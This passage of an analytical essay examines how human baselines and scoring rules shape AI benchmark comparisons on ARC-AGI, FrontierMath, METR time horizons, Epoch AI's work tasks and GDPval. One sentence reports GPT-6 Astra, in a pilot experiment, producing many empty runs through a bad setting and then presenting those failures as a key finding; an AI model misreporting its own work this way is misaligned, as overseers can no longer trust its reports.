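The same data give an upper bound on the average tester's official score. The foundation lists how many levels the ten best attempts at each game completed. If every tester had matched the baseline on every level they finished, the average attempt would have scored between 59% and 64%. This is a range because the list leaves out the progress of attempts outside the top ten.

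The real average must be lower than the ceiling, because roughly half the finishers on each level were slower than the baseline. If the faster half all earned the maximum of 115% and the slower half needed 1.5 to 2 times the baseline number of moves, the average score on a finished level would be 70% to 80%, and the average attempt would score between 40% and 50%. A forum user, momom2, guessed from the technical paper's charts that humans would average 40% to 80%, but the ceiling rules out the upper part of that range.

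| Human result on the 25 public games | Figure |
|---|---|
| Games that at least two testers completed | 100% |
| Levels completed, over all attempts | about 64% |
| Attempts that completed the game | 42% |
| Average official score, if every finisher matched the baseline | 59–64% |
| Average official score, rough estimate | 40–50% |

These figures may understate what people can do. Failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although testers had about 20 minutes for each game. Testers earned $5 per completed game in a 90-minute session, so they had a reason to leave hard games early. But the foundation designed the semi-private games, which the leaderboard uses, to be much harder than the public ones, so the average tester would probably score lower on them.

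### The "human panel" on ARC-AGI-2

The foundation's previous test, ARC-AGI-2, had a starker version of the same problem. Test takers see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the transformation, and apply it to a new grid. The leaderboard scored the "human panel" at 100%. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, this meant that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task had solved at least part of it. The writer knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

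An average of about 4.8 people solved each of those tasks, so the average tester was right about half the time, and at most 53% of the time. Another forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, puts the average person's score at 60%. The foundation has also used that figure, but it is unclear which set of tasks it covers.

The panel pools human results generously, so the date when AI passed "humans" depends on which human figure is the baseline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, level with the average tester. In November 2026 its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, still below the panel but far above any estimate for a typical person.

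### Scores from March to November

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The *standard harness* is the software the foundation uses to test every company's models in the same way. It carries a model's written replies from one move to the next, but not its hidden reasoning. The *provider adapter* also keeps the hidden reasoning and uses the company's own tools to condense long conversations.

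| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

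The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% in November.

Near the top, small differences in play separate the scores. One game out of 55 is worth about 1.8 points, so Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% is equivalent to failing one game completely and losing a quarter of another. Much smaller systems have also done well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate competition with 72.56%. The winning entries in that competition are open source and can run offline.

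ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. These figures are for its run at the highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a lower setting. The move counts are strong evidence that it is better than the median of people who finish, but weaker evidence of how it compares with the best person, because about half the finishers on each level also match or beat the baseline.

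AI systems passed the typical tester earlier. Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games with the standard harness in July, according to Han and colleagues, which is at the bottom of the range estimated above for the average attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness on harder games, which was almost certainly better than the average attempt, although the leaderboard's human reference was 100%.

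### One model, several harnesses

The gap between the last two columns of the table is larger than most gaps between companies. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two with the adapters. The winner therefore depends on the column, though this is not strictly a ranking reversal because the columns come from separate runs on the same set of games.

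Mixing the columns has already misled people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%, and much of the coverage compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness, and that her own publication had made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold improvement.

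An earlier comparison probably mixed scores from two sets of games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done, and that the official test was holding GPT-5.6 Sol back. The model scored 38.3% when its hidden reasoning was kept and long conversations were condensed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The 38.3% is about three times the 13.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the public games, and about five times its 7.8% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI reported that its scores had tripled, so the 38.3% was presumably for the public games, where Claude Opus 5 had scored 40.7% without any help.

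Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how much each part of a harness adds. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and changed only the software around it.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official version, grid given as text | 13.3% |
| Grid given as an image | 47.3% |
| Higher limits on moves and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, condensed when too long | 65.8% |
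| Two note files and advice on building a model of the game | 70.1% |
| Stored images of every past position, which the model can inspect | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values for any pixel | 99.0% |

Each row keeps the changes above it, so the gain credited to each part depends on the order in which the researchers added them. For instance, the switch to images gave the largest single gain, but in the full harness text grids did about as well as images.

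The third row is relevant to the foundation's own limits. In official runs, a model must stop after using five times the baseline number of moves on a level. The technical paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But levels open in order, so a model stopped on level 3 also loses any chance at levels 4 to 6, where it might have played well. Relaxing the limits added 4.3 points in this experiment, though the time limit changed too.

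The foundation at first refused to count harness results on its official leaderboard. It had seen a harness from Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leave it at 0% on another, so the help was specific to particular games. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that high scores there are not evidence of general ability. Retries are another reason for caution about public results. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a stronger model to rerun the games on which their first model scored below 80 and kept the better score, whereas the human testers had one attempt.

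These objections don't apply to the provider adapter, which contains no advice about the games. Since September the foundation has reported scores for both the standard harness and the adapter. It considers the standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and the adapter a test of a model with the features its maker designed for it. Chollet accepted that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but thought this was fine if companies report the settings and cost.

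The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people than the standard harness does. A person who has worked out that the blue square is a door still knows it on the next move, but in the standard harness a model keeps that knowledge only if it wrote it in its reply. This may explain why, in the foundation's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning turned off but 17.5% with a little reasoning. With no hidden reasoning to lose, the model may have put more of its thinking into the replies, which the harness preserved. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings.

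### Is squaring fair?

momom2's complaint is that the rule punishes below-human play quadratically "for no reason" and gives the hardest levels extra weight, so that the score is informative only for systems already close to the human baseline. momom2 adds that the baseline is noisy, since on some levels it is close to the best possible play and on others far from it, and that the caps hide how far a system exceeds people. The last point has proved right. An AI that ties with the baseline on every level scores 100%, and so does one that needs half as many moves, although without the caps the second would score 400%.

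The foundation squares the ratio because it considers a linear rule too lenient on inefficient play, since an AI that needs twice as many moves would still get half marks. It took the general idea from robot navigation, where a standard measure multiplies success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path the robot took. That measure is linear, so the foundation added the squaring itself.

Squaring exaggerated the gap between models and people in March, but did not create it. Models could use at most five times the baseline number of moves on a level, so removing the square would multiply the score for a completed level by at most 5, and counting only completion would multiply it by at most 25. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% would rise to at most 2.5% without squaring, and to at most 12.5% if the rule ignored moves but kept the level weights. Under the rule that ignores moves, the average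 tester would score about 60% on the public games. Without a limit on moves, the models might have scored higher, though mostly through trial and error.

The deeper disagreement is whether moves should count at all. The foundation uses the number of moves a player makes when first playing a game to measure how much experience the player needs to learn it. A program that tries everything will eventually finish many levels without understanding any of them. The leading entry in a 2025 preview contest used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. Counting only completed levels would make such a system look closer to a human learner than it is.

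Squaring matters less in recent results. Before the launch, the foundation expected that AI systems would finish games but need many more moves than people. It now reports a "binary-like pattern", in which leading models, once they understand a game, generally play it about as efficiently as people do. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels (78%) and matched or beat the baseline on 66% of those, yet had an official score of 59.4%. Much of the difference comes from the 40 levels it never finished, because a game's unfinished levels always include the last ones, which carry the most weight.

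Counting moves also leaves out the cost of computing. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its testers about $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for success. If they completed 42% of their attempts, a completed game cost about $35, a tenth as much. That comparison will shift as computing gets cheaper. Which measure matters more depends on the use. A robot that breaks something with every wrong move, or a laboratory that pays for each experiment, needs a system that learns from few tries, and can justify spending a lot on computing between them. Cost per puzzle is the better measure for someone who wants thousands of simple puzzles solved on a computer where moves are free.

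## FrontierMath: one contest, several human baselines

In March 2025 Epoch AI held a contest to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, its own test of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. About forty strong mathematicians, in eight teams, worked on 23 of the problems. Epoch AI gave the same 23 to OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on the test. Epoch AI reports that the model solved 22% and the average team 19%, while 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. The model therefore beat the average team but not the eight teams combined. Epoch AI's later adjustments for difficulty changed all three figures.

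### How the contest worked

FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, often a single whole number. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. Tier 1 problems are roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate level and Tier 3 early research level. Epoch AI added a harder Tier 4 after the contest.

Contestants needed a PhD, a very strong record in student competitions, or similar evidence of ability. Teams of four or five had four and a half hours. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask outsiders for help. Seven "general" problems were within reach of a good undergraduate. The other sixteen, called "advanced", all came from Tier 3 and covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, fields in which some contestants were experts.

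That selection favoured people, because the full test covers many more fields. Epoch AI thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full test if breadth of knowledge counts, but the contest was meant to compare reasoning.

Each of the 23 problems was worth 4.3 percentage points. The model, o4-mini, solved five and the average team about 4.4, a difference of roughly half a problem, and Epoch AI called the two roughly on par. Most teams solved between three and six, so a team that solved six beat the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini.

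### Eight tries against one

The 35% figure is the share of problems that at least one of the eight teams solved, whereas the model had one try at each problem. If each team has a 10% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight will solve it.

Pooling raises machine scores too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in each of two runs and 17% across both, because the runs solved some different problems. Pooling across models can add much more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, 57% of FrontierMath's problems had been solved by at least one model, while Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, solved 38% of Tiers 1–3 in a single run.

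Averaging, by contrast, understates what a complete team could score, because none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced fields. A team without a topologist will probably fail the topology problems however good its members are. Suppose a specialist solves a quarter of the problems in their own field, nobody else solves any, and each team has specialists in two of the four fields. The average team then solves 12.5% of the advanced problems, half of the 25% that a team with all four specialists would solve. If four teams cover each field, the pooled score is 68%, nearly three times the complete team's score. For the actual contest, Epoch AI estimated the human score at around 20% to 30%, between the average and pooled scores.

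### Reweighting by difficulty

Hard problems made up 70% of the contest but 40% of the full test. To estimate what people would score on the full test, Epoch AI weighted the success rate in each tier by that tier's share of the full test. This raised the average team's score to about 30%, the teams' pooled score to 52% and the model's score to about 37%.

These percentages are enough to work out which tiers the solved problems came from, because the contest had so few problems in each tier and the model solved none that every team had missed.

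| Tier | Problems in the contest | Solved by o4-mini | Solved by at least one team | Share of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 40% |

The model's adjusted score is 0.20 × 1/4 + 0.40 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 2/16 = 36.7%. For the pooled teams, the first fraction is 4/4 and the total is 51.7%.

The pooled teams' entire lead comes from three undergraduate-level problems. On the advanced problems, all the specialists together solved only the same two that the model solved alone. This limits how much the missing specialists could have mattered. A complete team could have gained at most two problems, or 9 percentage points, over the average, unless it solved a problem that all eight real teams missed.

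After reweighting, each Tier 2 problem is worth 13.3 points, against 5 for a Tier 1 problem and 2.5 for a Tier 3 one. If o4-mini had solved one Tier 2 problem instead of two, its adjusted score would have been 23%. It scored 19% on the full test, about half the adjusted score it received. Epoch AI suspected that the contest's easier problems were easy even for their tiers, and doubted the adjustment method. Luck may also have played a part, since a model that solves 20% of Tier 2 problems would get at least two out of three about 10% of the time.

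The human figures may also be too high. If they are inflated by the same factor, the average team would score about 15% on the full test and the pooled teams about 27%. This correction is crude because different problems are hard for people and for models.

| Comparison | People | o4-mini | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team, contest problems | 19% | 22% | model |
| Pooled teams, contest problems | 35% | 22% | people |
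| Average team, both sides reweighted | 30% | 37% | model |
| Pooled teams, both sides reweighted | 52% | 37% | people |
| Average team reweighted, model's real score on the full test | 30% | 19% | people |

The last row reverses the order for the average team only because the adjustment was applied to one side. Epoch AI nevertheless chose 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath, and a reader would naturally compare that range with the model's 19%.

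Reweighting the problems can never put the model ahead of the pooled teams, because they solved every problem it solved and three more. On the eight problems that needed no more than undergraduate background, the model and the average team each solved about half, and the pooled teams solved 75%.

### The contest's own points

The organisers ranked the teams by a different rule, which gave one point for each general problem solved and two for each advanced one. A team also gained a point for each of the five categories (general and the four advanced fields) in which it had a right answer. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400. Epoch AI also promised every participant $150 in its announcement, *FrontierMath competition*.

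Under this rule, the model's three general and two advanced answers earn 7 points, and category bonuses bring its total to 9 or 10 out of 44, depending on whether the two advanced problems came from the same field. A team that solved five problems or fewer could at best have tied with the model. A team that solved six would have beaten it by a point if those six included the two advanced problems the model solved. A team that solved six general problems and no advanced ones would have scored 7 and lost, despite solving more problems than the model. The overall percentages don't show which teams solved the advanced problems, so they aren't enough to determine whether any team beat the model on points. The average team would have trailed the model whatever mix of problems it solved.

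The contest's points gave hard problems more weight than easier ones, while the reweighting gives them less. An advanced problem was worth two general ones in the contest, but in the reweighted score it is worth half of a Tier 1 problem and less than a fifth of a Tier 2 problem. Neither weighting is a mistake, because the points were meant to get teams to try hard problems in several fields, while the reweighting estimates a score on a different set of problems.

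### Epoch AI's conclusion and its doubts

Epoch AI concluded that AI was not yet unambiguously superhuman on FrontierMath but probably soon would be, and that models would probably pass the 30–50% range by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's main doubt about the human figure was the time limit. The model took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem. Teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, which is less than 12 minutes per problem, or about 50 minutes of one person's time if the members split the problems between them. Contestants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. It thought people might do substantially better with more time, and cited research on machine-learning tasks in which people kept improving after AI had levelled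 off.

It also noted that the contestants came mostly from the Boston area, which has few specialists in analysis, and that the questions do not directly represent mathematical research. The scores also did not show whether the models were reasoning or guessing, which is the usual weakness of tests that grade only the final answer.

### Corrections to the test

The contest used the original version of FrontierMath, which turned out to contain many errors. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while running the test. Epoch AI then screened the problems with two AI models and had mathematicians check what they flagged. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

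The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. That left 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

Epoch AI had also changed the conditions before that. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text, because they kept reaching the limit. In January 2026 it fixed two Tier 4 problems, one of which had a faulty grader that had marked five right answers wrong.

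| Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | old | 19% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | old | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | old | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | – | 97.6% |

Epoch AI's forecast came true a little late. GPT-5.4 Pro reached the top of the human range in early 2026 with a score of 50%, a record at the time (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Errors in the test may explain the delay, since a model could earn the point for a problem with a wrong reference answer only by making the same mistake. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected version and the ranking of models stayed similar.

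### Do current models beat every human figure?

Claude Fable 5's 87% on Tiers 1–3 is higher than every human figure from the contest, including the 52% for the pooled teams on the full test and the 75% on the undergraduate-background problems. But the contestants worked on the uncorrected problems. If errors were as common among those 23 problems as in the whole test, about ten of them were flawed.

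Suppose that no team solved any of the ten problems, and that one was in Tier 2 and nine were in Tier 3. Dropping them would raise the pooled, reweighted score from 52% to 71%, still well short of 87%. The score would reach 87% only if the teams had solved all ten and been marked wrong, which is very unlikely. So the result holds under every reasonable reading of the contest, though the contest tested about forty people for one afternoon.

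OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to much of it, so its own scores deserve extra scrutiny. Epoch AI withholds some problems and solutions from OpenAI for comparison. On the old Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI's access can't explain Claude Fable 5's score, because Anthropic, a competitor, built that model.

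A more demanding human baseline is the people who wrote the problems. Tier 4's writers, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question, so as a group they score 100%, except on problems that contain errors. A machine can at best tie with them. OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or one miss in the 41 private Tier 4 problems. If machines may pool their attempts too, they have already tied, since henry reports that by September 2026 every Tier 4 problem had been solved by at least one model. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one, written by Jay Pantone, who said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was close to his own.

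For Epoch AI's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and asked models for proofs that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, on a budget of $300 per problem. Although 3% is far below 97.6%, both problems were still open in August 2026, so each solution beat the pooled efforts of everyone who had tried. By late October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, whether by people or by AI.

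## Research and office tasks: time allowed and the pass mark

In *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, compared human experts and AI agents on the same research tasks at several time limits. As in chess, shorter limits favoured the AI. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

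### Two hours or 32

RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. A contestant starts with a working but mediocre program and tries to improve its score. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Because the tasks are scored in different units, the researchers rescaled the scores on each one so that the starting program gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1, then averaged the results.

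The "four times" figure depends on where this scale puts its zero. Suppose the starting program answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly and the reference solution answers 80. An agent that answers 68 scores 0.4 and a person who answers 62 scores 0.1, so the agent scores four times as much with only six more correct answers. The agent would also rank above the person if we just counted correct answers.

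The human scores at two and 32 hours both come from eight-hour attempts. The two-hour score is what the experts had achieved two hours in, when some may still have been reading the code because they had six hours left. The 32-hour score is the best of four attempts, not the result of one person working for 32 hours. If half of all attempts score 1.0 and the other half 0.2, the average is 0.6 but the expected best of four is 0.95. The agents' scores were also the best of several runs, so both sides gained from taking the best score.

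The 2024 agents ran on models that are now many generations old, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models now usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models did less well on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

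Hours are an awkward unit for comparing experts with AI agents, because an hour of an expert's time and an hour of an agent's cost very different amounts. In July METR (2026) proposed using money instead, with an *expenditure horizon* defined as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

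A team that can use both agents and people should switch to people before reaching the budget where the two draw level. Suppose an agent's first 1% costs $500 and each further 1% costs twice as much as the last, while people cost $2,500 for each 1%. The agent stays ahead until both have spent about $11,000. But its fourth 1% costs $4,000, so the team should switch after the third, when it has spent $3,500.

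### Time horizons and the success rate

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also from METR, introduced a measure that doesn't require people and machines to have the same time limit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time.

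The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Setting *p* to 80% gives *t* = *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), so the 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon when the curve is shallow (a small *β*). The first two figures below are METR's for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). They imply that *β* is about 0.8, and the formula gives the other two rows.

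| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The required success rate can also change which model is ahead. In late 2025, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. At 80%, the OpenAI model led, with 32 minutes to Claude's 27. Each model's two figures come from the same set of runs. The estimates are too rough to be sure that either lead was real. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the figures from METR's later task set, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% range from 2.7 to 10.4.

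In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours, at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about eleven times for Claude Opus 4.5. If the ratio for current models falls between these two, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to roughly two and a half to five hours at 80%. The 80% figure is more useful to somebody who wants to hand over work without checking it.

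None of these numbers measures how long a model takes. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for 27 hours, or that it has an even chance of completing each 27-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

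Speed should be measured separately from accuracy. OpenAI reported both for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, so the newer model did better on both measures.

### How firm is the human clock?

The averages leave out people who failed, as the ARC-AGI-3 baseline did. Here, this makes tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the models' horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much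 more reliable than any single horizon. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the curves from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a tiny improvement in a model can add many minutes to its horizon. The 80% figures of 25, 27 and 32 minutes are in that range or just at its edge, which is another reason not to read much into their order.

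The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. It gives them to people with no prior knowledge of the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced colleague's. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the result as a whole.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores and put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its in-house work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is almost certainly too high, because it is about as long as the 50% horizon that METR measured more than two months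 later. With a rough range of two and a half to five hours instead, the benchmark horizon is 12 to 25 times OpenAI's figure. That gap is still large, and it fits METR's finding about messy work.

### Epoch AI's staff standard

METR's tasks have a built-in pass mark because the model either completes the task or doesn't. Office work is usually partly right and partly wrong, so a grader can report either how much of it was right or whether it was good enough to use.

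In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each result against a *rubric*, a list of requirements that a member of staff would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but that a supervisor would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

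A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task.

| Rule | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the rubric met | 65% | 82% | AI does most of the job, and Claude leads by 17 points |
| Tasks done to staff standard | 0 | 0 | AI cannot do any of the job, and the models tie |

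Both headlines are accurate. An average mark is better for comparing models that all fail, because pass-or-fail scoring gives them all zero. But an average could rank two models in the wrong order for a particular use. A model that does half its tasks perfectly and gets 30% on the others averages 65%. A model that gets 82% on every task would rank higher, although only the first produces any work that an employer could use as it stands.

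Pass rates can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Under this assumption, going from 65% to 82% barely changes the pass rate, while going from 95% to 99% more than doubles it. Actual pass rates are probably somewhat higher, because real errors tend to cluster in the hard tasks, which leaves more tasks with no errors. The same pattern appears in AA-Briefcase, an Artificial Analysis test of multi-week projects built from scattered emails, messages and meeting notes. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the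 91 tasks.

A model with an average score of 82% may save less than 82% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier items, for instance by suggesting good research directions without turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, checking the model's draft takes two, and the missing items account for half the work. The draft then saves three hours, but if the employee has to start again, the two hours of checking are wasted.

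The result also depends on where the pass mark is set. In the November round, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, so using a contractor's standard would have changed the result from "none" to at least one. Staff standard is also a demanding human baseline because it requires finished work, so an employee's first draft would fail if it needed revising.

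The choice of tasks helps keep the number of passes at zero. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing the task was sensible for a test meant to show what AI can't yet do. But if the organisers keep removing tasks that models can do, "no model passed any task" could stay true while AI takes over more and more of the job.

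### Does a tie count?

Another possible pass mark is whether the machine's work is better than a professional's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts in the same occupation compare the professional's work with the model's without knowing which is which, then choose the better one or declare a tie.

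OpenAI's headline figure is usually the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. For the GPT-5.2 models of December 2025, it also gave the share of clear wins. The other columns follow from these figures by subtraction.

| Model | Model wins | Ties | Professional wins | Model wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% |

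GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore matched or beat the professionals in 71% of comparisons, but beat them in slightly less than half. The professionals matched or beat the model in 50.2%. The scoring rule also changes GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is 3.2 points when ties count as successes and 10.2 points when they don't.

When ties are possible, 50% is the wrong mark for equality, whether or not ties count as wins. If two equally good contestants tie in a share *τ* of comparisons, each wins (1 − *τ*)/2 and wins or ties (1 + *τ*)/2. At GPT-5.2 Thinking's tie rate, an equally good contestant would have 39.5% clear wins and 60.5% wins or ties. The model was about ten points above both marks, so it did better than the professionals overall under either rule. Comparing its 49.8% clear wins with 50% would wrongly suggest that it was slightly behind.

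Ties should count when the question is whether a model can replace a professional on a task, because work that an expert finds equally good is good enough. To support a claim that the model is *better* than professionals, its wins should be compared with theirs. By March 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of comparisons. The professionals won the other 17%, so the model won more often than they did unless at least 66% of all comparisons were ties.

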